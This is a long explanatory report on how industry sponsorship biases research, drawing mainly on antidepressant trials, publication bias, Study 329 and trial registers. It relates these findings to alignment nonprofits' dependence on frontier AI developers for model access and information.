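# What AI safety can learn from industry-sponsored research in medicine and other fields

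## How a sponsor can influence research about its own product

Industry-sponsored research is scientific work that a company supports with money, materials, data or access, and in whose result the company has an interest. The company is called the *sponsor*. Drug makers run trials of their own drugs, food companies pay for nutrition studies, oil companies pay for university work on energy, and social media companies share data with academics who study how social media affects people. Researchers have repeatedly found, especially in medicine, that sponsored studies produce results more favorable to the sponsor than other studies do, and several fields have written rules in response. Research on AI safety now has sponsors too. Much of it examines models that belong to a handful of companies, and the nonprofits that examine them need those companies' cooperation.

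### Why companies study their own products

The drug and device industries paid for 58% of biomedical research in the United States in 2007, according to *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (2012). Lisa Bero, a professor of medicine and public health who studies bias in research, writes in the Canadian higher-education magazine Academic Matters that industry's share of medical research worldwide had reached two-thirds by 2011. A sponsor may do as little as supply free drugs for a trial, or it may handle everything from the first plan to a published paper with no academic author.

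Some of this spending is compulsory, because regulators will not approve a new drug without trials and generally leave the maker to pay for them. Companies also know their products best and tend to hear first when something goes wrong. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) points out that any company that does its due diligence will routinely uncover problems, and that internet companies may do so more than most because their products routinely record what users do. Research also helps sell products, and internal documents from drug companies show that they treat studies and journal articles as part of their marketing, as Bero told the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023).

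Industry-sponsored research benefits the public. *Industry sponsorship bias in randomized controlled trials of digital cognitive behavioral therapy* (2025) notes that it spares taxpayers the cost of most drug trials and that company money may be the only funding available in some areas. One of its examples is the blue light-emitting diode, which Shuji Nakamura developed at the Japanese company Nichia and for which he later shared a Nobel Prize. Even Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who are severe critics of technology companies, do not want to separate industry from universities, because collaboration gives academics data they could not otherwise see and brings their findings into real products. A ban on sponsored research would lose these benefits, so it is useful to know exactly where a sponsor's interest can influence a result.

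### Four points of influence

Bero describes a "cycle of bias" in which bias can enter through the question, the methods, the conduct of the study (here, mainly the analysis) and publication. It is a cycle because published results suggest the next questions. An imaginary company that sells a sleeping pill can illustrate all four.

*The choice of question.* The company pays for ten studies of how quickly people fall asleep after taking the pill, and for none on whether older users fall over in the night. Even if all ten are excellent, doctors who read them learn nothing about falls. Real sponsors' choices of question can also favor their products. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* (2019) describes a survey of projects sponsored by food companies, in which 40% were about lack of exercise and 10% were about highly processed food. Bero notes that research funded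 by the gambling industry tends to focus on the psychology and genes of addicts. This influence is hard to police because it leaves no flaw in any single study.

The company designs its trial to compare its pill with a placebo, an inert pill, rather than with the cheap older pill that doctors already prescribe. The trial can then show that the new pill works without showing whether anyone should switch to it. According to the same 2019 article, a 2006 overview found that most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. There are good reasons for placebo trials, and regulators often accept them, which is partly why the choice attracts so little notice.

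A sponsor that designs a study also chooses what to measure and when. X, then called Twitter, studied whether fact-checking notes written by users slow the spread of false posts. Its researchers measured the drop in engagement after a note appeared and found a meaningful effect. But most sharing happens before a note appears, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that measuring all sharing, before and after the note, would have led to a very different conclusion.

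*The analysis.* The sleeping-pill researchers plan to judge the pill by total hours slept. The hours barely change, but patients report feeling more rested, so they present restedness as the main finding. This is *outcome switching*, which means reporting a different main measure from the one chosen before the study began. It works because the more measures a trial has, the more likely it is that at least one will look good by chance. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. If a trial of a useless pill has ten independent measures, the probability that at least one passes this test is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

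An analyst can also change how strong the evidence must be for a result to count. Meta, the company behind Facebook, published work on benefits to users' well-being that used a looser significance threshold of 10%, while its studies with academics of possible political harms applied stricter corrections. Either standard is defensible, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues object to using the looser one for benefits and the stricter one for harms, because a result of a given strength can then count as a benefit but not as a harm.

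*The decision to publish.* The company runs six trials of the pill and sends only the two with favorable results to a journal. This creates *publication bias*, a distortion of the published record that occurs because some results are more likely to appear than others. A sponsor that runs its own trials can simply withhold the other results. When university researchers run the trials, the sponsor may rely on a *publication-control clause*, a contract term that lets it forbid, delay or change a publication. A milder term is *prepublication review*, which gives the sponsor the right to read and comment on a text before it appears, and sometimes the power to change it.

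Trials of the drug gabapentin illustrate the last two points together. Bero and her colleagues compared the company's internal documents with the medical literature. Bero told the National Academies workshop that, of 19 industry-sponsored trials of the drug for nerve pain, four reported their outcomes selectively, eleven involved selective analysis, and seven were never published. This would have been very difficult to detect from the published papers alone.

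A sponsor can influence research without anyone inventing data or being dishonest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a process called "industrial selection", in which a company chooses from a varied pool of scientists, funds those whose methods and opinions already suit it, and then leaves them alone. The funded scientists publish more and advance faster, which helps spread their methods. Drug companies did this in heart medicine by backing researchers whose methods tended to show that drugs against irregular heartbeat were safe and effective.

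Gratitude may also influence researchers. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* (2026) cites the theory that small gifts create a sense of debt, which researchers repay without noticing. Checking a study's methods does not catch all of this influence. According to *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (2016), industry funding is associated with favourable results even after reviewers allow for other weaknesses in the methods. So funding may influence a study's results even when the sponsor's researchers are honest and competent.

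### Reading the measurements

The *funding effect* is the tendency of sponsored studies to favour the sponsor more than comparable studies paid for by others. The studies must be comparable because a company that tests only its most promising drugs does nothing wrong, but will get more good results than a public agency that tests everything.

Researchers often express the effect as a *risk ratio*, which is how often something happens in one group divided by how often it happens in another. Suppose 60 of 100 sponsored studies favour a product, compared with 40 of 100 independent ones. The risk ratio is 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5, so favourable results are one and a half times as common among the sponsored studies. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Trials use the same measure to compare groups of patients. A risk ratio of 0.8 for death means that the share of patients who died was a fifth lower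 on the drug than in the comparison group.

Any such figure comes from a limited number of cases, so researchers report it with a *95% confidence interval*. If the study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. For the 200 studies above, the interval runs from about 1.1 to 2.0. With only 20 studies in each group and the same percentages, it would run from about 0.8 to 2.9. That range includes 1, so the data would be compatible with no difference between the groups.

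Many studies measure results as scores rather than yes-or-no events, and the scales differ from study to study. To compare these results, researchers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the *standard deviation*, a measure of how widely individuals' scores spread around their average. If a drug improves scores on a depression scale by 2.4 points more than a placebo, and the standard deviation is 8 points, the effect is 0.3 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average patient on the drug does better than about 62% of patients on the placebo. Researchers commonly treat 0.2 as a small effect and 0.5 as a medium one.

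We can use these units to calculate how much damage selective publication can do by itself. Suppose companies run many honest trials of a treatment whose true effect is zero. Because each trial has a limited number of patients, the estimates scatter around zero in a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.2. Suppose also that only estimates above 0.1 reach a journal.

The cut-off is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 standard deviations above the centre of the curve. About 31% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point, so about 31 trials in 100 are published. Their average estimate is the standard deviation of the estimates times the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off, divided by the share of the curve beyond it. That gives 0.2 × 0.352 / 0.309, or about 0.23. The published trials therefore show a small but respectable benefit from a treatment that has none,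 even though each paper reports its own result accurately.

A stricter filter makes the exaggeration worse, because only the trials with the luckiest results pass. The last row of the table uses the conventional cut-off for statistical significance.

| Estimates that reach a journal | Share of trials that appear | Average published effect (true effect: 0) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0 |
| Above 0 | 50% | 0.16 |
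| Above 0.1 | 31% | 0.23 |
| Above 0.39 | 2.5% | 0.47 |

Careful statistical analysis by the reader does not help. Pooling the 31 published trials in the usual way gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.16 to 0.30, well above zero. The interval accounts for chance but not for the 69 missing trials, and adding more trials of the same kind would only narrow it around the wrong number.

It would help to know that 100 trials had started, which is the purpose of a *study register*, a public list where researchers enter studies when they begin. Others can then notice the ones that are never published. With *preregistration*, researchers also make a public, dated record of the study's question, measures and analysis before they know the results. Anyone can then compare the paper with the plan and see whether the main measure has changed.

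Neither measure affects which question the sponsor chooses to study, and registration does not fix a weak comparison. Both also need someone to check compliance. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that researchers routinely depart from their registered plans without disclosing it. A company that holds the data can also try out a study in private before it registers anything.

### What AI companies supply to alignment nonprofits

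*Alignment research* studies whether AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and how to make them do so. Nonprofits do some of this work, and some of them act as *outside evaluators*, organisations that are independent of a frontier developer and test its models or review its safety claims. A *frontier developer* is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Outside evaluators depend on these developers for several things, and money is often the least important of them.

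The first is the models themselves. Anyone can use a released model as a customer, but only the developer can give access to an unreleased one or to a version without the usual safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists both among the things the company has given outside testers, along with the raw "chain of thought", the text a model writes as it works through a problem. Testing also takes a lot of computing, which developers often provide free or as credits. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from frontier developers' employees. But it does use what it calls "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units of text by which developers charge for their models).

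Confidential information is even harder to replace. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety-relevant information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so the company shows it to chosen evaluators and lets them report their conclusions. Access to this information limits what evaluators can say. METR (2026), for example, tells its staff not to comment on AI developers based on non-public information.

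OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment or credits that never depend on the results, and some assessors decline. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026), the nonprofit is taking no fee for a six-week project inside OpenAI, though OpenAI will cover computing, devices and desk space. Developers also contribute their employees' time.

A nonprofit that turns down the money therefore still has a sponsor. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on non-public information from four companies. In notes to the report, METR writes that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected its judgement on matters such as which *redactions* (removals of particular information from a report at the sponsor's request) to contest. METR stands by its conclusions. But in one way it is in a weaker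 position than a medical researcher who falls out with a drug company. Once a drug is on the market, another funder can buy it and pay for a new trial, whereas an unreleased AI model is available only from its developer.

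## Drug trials and the measured effect of the sponsor

Drug trials are a good place to look for a funding effect. Many address nearly the same question and measure the results on standard scales, but companies pay for some while governments and universities pay for others. The figures people usually cite come from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh, Lisa Bero and three colleagues for Cochrane, an international organisation that gathers and assesses medical evidence.

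### The Cochrane review

Lundh and colleagues found 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with other such studies. They pooled the results of papers that had measured the same thing, and did not go back to the individual trials.

| What the papers compared | Risk ratio (sponsored / other studies) | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on efficacy favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
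| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies had results that favoured the product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did. The interval for harms is so wide that we can learn almost nothing from it about whether sponsored studies understate side effects.

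The ratio of 0.83 means that the conclusions of sponsored studies match their results less often than those of other studies. This matters because many people read only the conclusions. Bero told the National Academies workshop that journalists and readers who want a quick summary often pick up the conclusions. A separate Cochrane review found a similar pattern in systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question. Reviews whose authors had financial conflicts of interest reached favourable conclusions about twice as often as others, but the two studies that compared the reviews' results found no evidence that the results differed.

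Poor methods do not explain the gap. Cochrane's standard checks for a trial's risk of bias include whether patients were assigned to treatments at random, whether staff could guess the next patient's group, and whether too many patients dropped out. They also cover blinding, which means keeping patients or staff from knowing who receives which treatment. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most of these checks, and better on blinding. Lundh and colleagues concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard checks cannot explain. The checks can miss such a bias because they assess one trial at a time, so they cannot show how many other trials went unpublished.

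These ratios are easy to misuse because they describe how often studies favour a product, not how much they exaggerate its benefits. Nineteen papers reported on the size of effects, but in ways too different for the reviewers to pool. *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?* (Roig-Loscertales, 2026) describes a numerical correction that the philosopher Miriam Solomon has suggested for sponsored trials. If a sponsored trial finds that a drug makes pain relief three times as likely, Solomon would divide the three by 2.05, an odds ratio from the Cochrane review, and get 1.46. But this divides the size of an effect by a measure of how often studies have favourable results, so there is no reason to expect the answer to be the drug's true effect.

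### Better drugs and weaker comparators

The main objection to the Cochrane figures is that sponsored and independent studies may not be comparable. If companies are good at picking drugs that work, their trials will succeed more often even when nobody influences the results. Companies may also choose weaker comparators, which makes a favorable result easier to get but doesn't make it false.

Roig-Loscertales goes further and argues that we should stop talking about a "funding bias". Cochrane defines a bias as a systematic error, meaning that the average answer would still be wrong if researchers repeated the study many times. To show that something causes bias, researchers must describe the mechanism and then demonstrate that it shifts results. Roig-Loscertales thinks that nobody has done this for industry funding. Bero partly agrees about the mechanism. She told the workshop that studies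 like those in the Cochrane review show that funding bias exists but do not explain how it occurs.

The obvious way to answer the objection is to compare trials that tested the same two drugs against each other but had different sponsors. Many such trials exist for psychiatric drugs, because dozens of these drugs compete with one another and companies and academics have been comparing them since the 1970s.

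### The same drugs under different sponsors

The drug company Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993. Over the next 15 years or so, it paid for 14 trials that compared Effexor with Prozac, the bestselling antidepressant made by Eli Lilly. Effexor did better in 12 of them. Wyeth was not the sole funder of three other trials that compared the two drugs, and Effexor did better in one of those. All 17 trials were randomised and double-blind.

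This example comes from *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024). It is striking but too small to prove much. If Effexor's 13 wins had been spread at random across the 17 trials, the three other trials would have included at most one win about 12% of the time. So Tamar Oostrom, an economist at Ohio State University, made the same kind of comparison across two classes of drugs, antidepressants and antipsychotics. She started from a large published review of each and obtained the original reports where she could. Her main analysis covers 509 published trials.

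Oostrom counts a drug as sponsored in a trial if the company that makes or markets it paid for the trial, employed one of the authors or supplied the data through the company's website, or if the authors declared financial ties to the company. If Wyeth, the maker of Effexor, pays for a trial of Effexor against Prozac, the trial counts as a sponsored test of Effexor and an unsponsored test of Prozac. This definition is useful because independent trials are rare. Only 54 of the 509 trials had no link to the maker of any drug in them.

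For antidepressants, she measures efficacy as the share of patients whose depression score fell by at least half, usually after eight weeks. For antipsychotics, she uses the average improvement on a symptom scale. She always compares a drug's result with that of the placebo or the least effective drug in the same comparison. The antidepressant paroxetine shows how this works. In trials that its maker sponsored, 47% of patients on paroxetine responded, against 31% on placebo, a difference of 16 percentage points. Without the maker's involvement, the figures were 25% and 23%, a difference of 2 points. The gap between those differences, 14 points, is the estimated effect of sponsorship. (There was only one unsponsored paroxetine trial of this kind, so this figure too is shaky by itself.)

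Oostrom made 42 comparisons like this, each for one drug and one set of rivals, and in 31 of them the drug did better when its maker was the sponsor. She then put all the results on one scale and found that, against the same rival, a drug appeared on average 0.17 standard deviations more effective when its maker was the sponsor (95% confidence interval about 0.07 to 0.27). These standard deviations describe the spread of results between groups of patients in different trials, not between individual patients, so the usual rule that 0.2 is a small effect does not apply. The right comparison is with the average advantage of a drug over the placebo or weakest drug, which was 0.35, about twice the effect of sponsorship.

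Sponsored drugs were also 10 percentage points more likely to show a statistically significant advantage (on a base of 24%) and 28 points more likely to be the best drug in their trial (on a base of 39%).

Sponsors do test better drugs and choose weaker comparators, as the objection says, but this explains only part of the effect. If Oostrom ignores which drugs were in each trial, the gap between sponsored and unsponsored groups is 0.38 standard deviations. More than half of that disappears when she accounts for the drugs, partly because companies test more effective ones and partly because placebo groups, which never have a sponsor, no longer lower the unsponsored average. For a given drug, the comparators in sponsored trials were about 0.13 standard deviations less effective, judging by their results in other trials. After accounting for both the drugs tested and their comparators, a gap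 of 0.17 standard deviations remains.

The timing of trials doesn't seem to explain the remainder, since the estimate stays at about 0.14 if Oostrom adjusts for the years since approval or drops all the trials from before it. Timing could have mattered because companies run more of their trials early in a drug's life, and a drug that reaches the market may have had lucky early results that later trials don't match. The estimate falls further, to 0.10, if she gives large trials more weight than small ones, which suggests that sponsorship makes less difference in large trials.

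The effect was largest where companies competed directly. Among pairs of drugs that only industry had tested, it was 0.25 standard deviations on a base of 0.30. Among pairs with at least one trial that industry didn't sponsor, it was 0.16 on a base of 0.41. We would expect this if sponsors cause the difference, because Wyeth and Eli Lilly have opposite interests when they each test Effexor against Prozac, while a university has no financial reason to prefer either drug.

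### Trial design or selective publication

Sponsors might get these results by designing trials that suit their drugs, or by publishing the trials that went well. Oostrom tests each possibility separately.

Her data on trial design cover the number of patients, the length of the trial, the dose, how ill the patients were at the start, how many dropped out, and their age and sex. She first works out how each of these relates to the success of each drug. If a drug does better in older patients, for instance, a trial of that drug with many older patients gets a higher predicted result. She then checks whether sponsored trials have higher predicted results. Their predictions are only slightly higher, and the design features she can observe account for about 4% of the sponsorship effect.

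That 4% is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from −38% to 45%, so design could still explain nearly half of the effect. Oostrom also lacks data on how closely staff monitored patients, what other illnesses the patients had, and how willing they were to keep taking the drug. A company that knows its product well might choose any of these to favour its drug.

The evidence on publication is stronger. Oostrom has results from 77 trials that never appeared in a journal. They come from the two reviews, which drew on sources such as regulators' files and company records. A result one standard deviation better raised the chance of publication by 15 percentage points for sponsored drugs and by 3 points for unsponsored drugs, and the 3-point increase could easily be random variation. In the unpublished trials that were also unregistered, sponsored drugs did about 0.18 standard deviations worse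 than the same drugs without their makers' support.

How much of the effect this explains depends on how many unpublished trials there are, and here Oostrom has to make assumptions. She looked up antidepressant trials that researchers had registered between 2006 and 2010 and found 163 that met her criteria. Only 23% had results in her data, so for every trial that she could see, about four had probably taken place. She then added unpublished trials to her sample and estimated the sponsorship effect again:

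| Assumption about unpublished trials | Share of the sponsorship effect that disappears |
|---|---|
| The 77 known trials are the only ones | About 20% |
| Each of the 77 stands for four trials | About 50% |
| All trials in the data, published or not, are one in four of those conducted | About 90% |

Oostrom concludes that selective publication explains most of the effect. This is plausible, but the 90% depends on including each of the 77 known trials 19 times, which assumes that all the missing trials resembled them. The known trials may be unusual, since somebody found them. Some of the missing trials may also have stopped early or failed for ordinary reasons, without producing a result that anyone would want to hide. The table is best read as showing that selective publication could explain nearly all of the effect, and that it explains about a fifth even if no other trials are missing.

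Oostrom's method also leaves out some of the ways a sponsor can influence a paper. Wherever possible, she uses the same standard measure of efficacy for every trial, whatever its authors chose to emphasise. Outcome switching and overly favourable conclusions therefore hardly affect her estimate, although they do affect doctors who read the trial papers.

These findings partly answer Roig-Loscertales, since they provide both a mechanism and a measured effect, but they also support part of the argument. If the mechanism is mainly selective publication, industry funding does not create a new kind of bias, and readers might do better to ask which trials are missing than to discount every sponsored paper by the same amount.

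### After journals required registration

If missing trials contribute to the sponsorship effect, making them visible should reduce it. From July 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include several leading medical journals, agreed to publish new trials only if researchers had registered them before enrolling patients. Oostrom compares trials published up to 2005 with those published later. The sponsorship effect was 0.22 standard deviations in the earlier group and 0.155 lower in the later group, a statistically significant fall of 70%, to about 0.07.

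She also compares registered with unregistered trials directly. The effect was 0.19 in unregistered trials and almost exactly zero in registered ones. This comparison is weaker, because only 12% of the patient groups in her published sample came from registered trials, and the difference is significant only at the looser 10% threshold.

The results are encouraging for preregistration, but the journals' rule may not be their only cause. In 2007 the United States passed a law that required companies to report the results of many trials, and attitudes to openness were changing at the same time. Oostrom writes that it is difficult to separate these causes. The law may have had little effect by itself. She cites estimates that fewer than half of the trials complied, and notes that nobody had been fined as of 2020.

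The effect may also have begun to shrink before 2005. When Oostrom leaves out trials from before 1991, the sponsorship effect over the remaining period is 0.10 instead of 0.17. These early trials therefore raise the average for the years before the rule, and some of the 70% fall may reflect the difference between the 1980s and the 1990s.

Finally, registration did not make most of the missing results public. The 163 trials that Oostrom used to estimate the number of missing studies were all registered after the rule took effect, and more than three-quarters of them had no results in her data. If sponsors could still leave so many trials unpublished, it is unclear why the effect nearly vanished. Perhaps companies became more careful about which results they withheld once outsiders could see that a trial existed, or perhaps the other reforms mattered more than registration. Oostrom's data cannot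 settle this, and she describes the evidence only as suggestive.

### Beyond psychiatric drugs

It is unclear how far these findings apply to other drugs. Psychiatrists score depression and psychosis by observing patients, which leaves more room for judgement than a blood test does. But responses to antidepressants are hard to predict, so sponsors may be less able to select favourable patients than in, say, cancer trials. Even within psychiatry, most of the evidence comes from antidepressants. For antipsychotics alone, the estimate was 0.09, and the data were compatible with no effect.

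The best evidence from the rest of medicine suggests a smaller effect, and one that depends on what the sponsor does. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined eight studies covering 2,725 trials. These studies compared trials within the same meta-analysis, which statistically pools trials on the same question, so the treatments were at least similar. A ratio below 1 means that commercially funded trials showed larger benefits. The overall ratio was 0.95, with a confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.06, so there was no clear effect.

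But the eight studies had not all measured the same thing. Some recorded only whether a company paid, and for these the ratio was 1.06, again with no clear effect. Others assessed whether the funder was in a position to influence the trial, and for these the ratio was 0.88, with an interval of 0.79 to 0.97, which means that trials at high risk of such influence exaggerated benefits by about 12% on average. Nejstgaard and colleagues had planned this split in advance, which makes the result more credible, though they say it needs confirmation. If it holds up, a sponsor's control over the design, analysis or reporting of a study matters more than its money. That would be important for AI safety nonprofits that refuse developers' money but depend on their cooperation.

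The same research group has also built a larger database, described in Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues' *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*. It holds 4,936 trials, more than a third of which do not report who funded them. A preliminary analysis of about a fifth of the data gave a ratio of 0.90, with an interval of 0.84 to 0.96. Cochrane Denmark & CEBMO's *Annual Report 2025* gave 2026 as the expected date for the main results.

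The exaggerations of 10% and 12% compare odds, so they are not directly comparable to Oostrom's 50%, which measures something different. Suppose a drug truly cuts the odds of a heart attack by 20%, an odds ratio of 0.80. If sponsored trials exaggerate by a ratio of 0.90, they will show an odds ratio of 0.72, a cut of 28%. The apparent benefit is then two-fifths larger than the real one. For drugs with modest benefits, including many antidepressants, a small shift in the odds can be a large share of the drug's total effect.

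Some fields have too few independent trials for a reliable comparison. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, a study of cardiovascular trials, found no link between industry involvement and the size of effects, with a ratio of 1.01. But only 12% of its trials had no industry funding, and the study warns that it may have missed a link as a result. Independent trials are also scarce in cancer research. *Industry and federally backed cancer trials diverge in goals, analysis finds* (Allen, 2026) reports that industry sponsored just over 80% of the cancer trials listed on the main American register between 2008 and 2024, and that federally backed trials tended to have different goals.

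Other recent work mostly repeats the simple comparison of success rates. *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism* (2025) reports positive results in 10 of 15 industry trials and 15 of 35 trials that researchers had initiated themselves. The risk ratio is about 1.6, but with so few trials the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.9 to 2.6. Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials* describes a study of 600 of the most-cited trials published after 2018, which also found that industry-sponsored trials typically favoured the sponsor, though the researchers said that this did not necessarily prove bias.

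This work offers little evidence about sponsors that supply something other than money. The science writer Hilda Bastian points out in *There's Still Too Much Uncertainty About Conflict of Interest Bias* that the Cochrane review does not define sponsorship precisely or distinguish between amounts and types of it. Scott Graham and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2022 and found only one study of whether supplying the drug biases the results. It showed no effect, but it was small, and Bastian found nothing better when she looked again.

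## Hidden antidepressant trials and the registers that followed

In Oostrom's data, paroxetine did much better in its maker's trials. One of the best-documented cases of a company misreporting a trial also involves paroxetine. Outsiders eventually obtained patients' records and compared them with the published paper, which is rare. By then, journals and governments had begun to demand that companies register their trials.

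### Study 329

In 1994, the drug company SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), began testing paroxetine on adolescents with major depression. The trial, Study 329, enrolled 275 patients aged 12 to 18 at 12 psychiatric centres in North America. For eight weeks, each patient took paroxetine, an older antidepressant called imipramine, or a placebo. The protocol, the company's written plan for the trial, set two main measures and six secondary ones. The main measures were the fall in a patient's score on the Hamilton depression scale, which runs from 0 to 52, and the share of patients whose score fell by at least half or ended at 8 or below.

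A paper on the trial, published in a psychiatric journal in 2001, concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective at these ages. It gave results for eight measures, and the only ones with statistically significant results were the four that were not in the protocol. According to the company's internal report, those four belonged to an analysis plan from about two months before anyone knew which patients had received which drug. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) write in *Restoring Study 329* that they repeatedly asked GSK for evidence of this plan and never received any.

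The internal report compared paroxetine with placebo on 28 measures. If a drug did nothing and the measures were independent, the chance that at least one would reach significance would be 1 − 0.95²⁸, or about 76%. Measures of depression overlap, so the real chance was lower, but overlap also makes it more likely that several will reach significance together.

According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on ghostwriting in medicine, a writer at a communications company produced all the drafts of the paper from a summary of the internal report, with limited input from the named authors. SmithKline Beecham then sent the paper to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine outside its approved uses. The paper's authors have denied that it was ghostwritten, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025).

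Study 329 was one of several trials of paroxetine in depressed children, and the first to be published in a journal. In an internal document that became public in 2004, the company acknowledged that neither Study 329 nor another trial, Study 377, had shown that the drug worked in minors. It planned to publish the favourable parts of Study 329 anyway. Also in 2004, the attorney general of New York sued GSK for consumer fraud. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, the suit alleged that GSK had suppressed and misreported trial data to make paroxetine look safe and effective for depressed children.

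GSK settled within months and agreed to post summaries of its trial results online. Sugarman, Loree and colleagues could therefore analyse every placebo-controlled trial of paroxetine that the company had sponsored, published or not, in *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* (2014). In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle a much larger set of American civil and criminal charges. These included unlawful promotion of paroxetine for adolescents and the allegation that the company had helped prepare and distribute a misleading article about Study 329.

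None of this corrected the paper. In 2013 a group of researchers asked several sponsors to publish their missing trials and correct their misreported ones, and announced that outsiders would do so if the sponsors refused. GSK replied that the 2001 paper "accurately reflects the honestly-held views" of its authors. But after negotiation it let Le Noury and colleagues read about 77,000 pages of anonymised patient forms through a remote system. GSK approved their analysis plan before they started.

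Le Noury and colleagues followed the trial's original protocol and found no significant benefit on any of the protocol's measures that they analysed. Hamilton scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 points on placebo, a difference of 1.6 points. The reported margins of error imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.7 to 3.9 for that difference. The company had designed the trial to detect a difference of 4 points, the smallest it considered clinically meaningful. A small benefit is therefore possible, but one of 4 points is unlikely.

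Le Noury and colleagues found clinically significant increases in suicidal thoughts and behaviour among patients on paroxetine, and in heart problems among those on imipramine. The original investigators had recorded some of the suicidal events under milder labels, such as "mood lability", which made them hard to see. Le Noury's team could check the detailed forms for only 34% of the patients.

The reanalysis also had authors with conflicts of interest. One was an expert witness for people suing GSK over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid another to analyse documents about Study 329. These conflicts matter little for the findings on benefit, where the researchers used the company's own measures. They matter more for the findings on harm, because the protocol had no fixed system for classifying side effects and the researchers had to choose one. The researchers put detailed data tables and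 their programming code online so that others could check their choices.

The journal first attached a warning to the 2001 paper in September 2025, three weeks after a lawyer sued the journal's owner and publisher for continuing to sell the article. By then, other papers had cited it 451 times. A judge later dismissed the suit, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*.

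### The regulator's files and the journals

To find out how common the problem was across companies, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used the files of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*. A company that wants a drug approved must tell the FDA about its trials of that drug, including the failures. The agency also knows which measure each trial was supposed to use. Its files therefore served as a study register long before a public one existed.

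Turner and colleagues collected the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants in 12,564 adult patients and searched for a publication matching each trial.

| FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published as positive | Published as negative | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared to be positive, but the FDA judged only 38 of all 74 trials (51%) to be positive. Most of this difference came from trials that were never published. Nearly a third of the trials that the FDA did not judge positive were published, but in a way that Turner and colleagues judged to convey success.

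The average effect of the drugs was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the literature exaggerated it by about a third. For individual drugs, the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69%. The drugs still beat placebo when the missing trials were included, so selective publication had made a real but modest benefit look larger. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. They also had no independent trials for comparison, because every trial had a sponsor that wanted the drug approved.

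Turner and different colleagues repeated the study in 2022 with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Half of the trials were negative, much as before, but seven of those 15 had appeared in journals as negative, compared with three of 36 in the earlier study. The published effect was about 0.05 standard deviations too high, roughly half the earlier exaggeration. The newer trials took place after the main reforms, so we would expect this improvement if the reforms had worked. With only four drugs, it could also reflect the habits of a few companies.

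### Three sets of rules

The United States had opened a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000 under a 1997 law. It was meant for trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases, and many sponsors ignored it. In 2004, a few months after New York sued GSK, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced its rule against publishing unregistered trials. The rule took effect in 2005.

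A company that wants to keep the option of publishing in a leading journal has to register its trial before it begins, when it doesn't yet know whether the result will be good. This timing matters because a company that already wanted to bury a trial would not mind if journals refused to publish it. Registration tells outsiders that the trial exists, but the rule does not oblige anyone to release its results.

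The American law of 2007 added that obligation. *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) sets out the law's main deadlines. The sponsor or lead researcher must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post results within 12 months of finishing data collection on a primary measure. The results must cover side effects and every primary and secondary measure. The law applies to most trials of FDA-regulated drugs and devices, but exempts the earliest stage of drug testing and small feasibility studies of devices. Its detailed requirements did not take effect until 2017.

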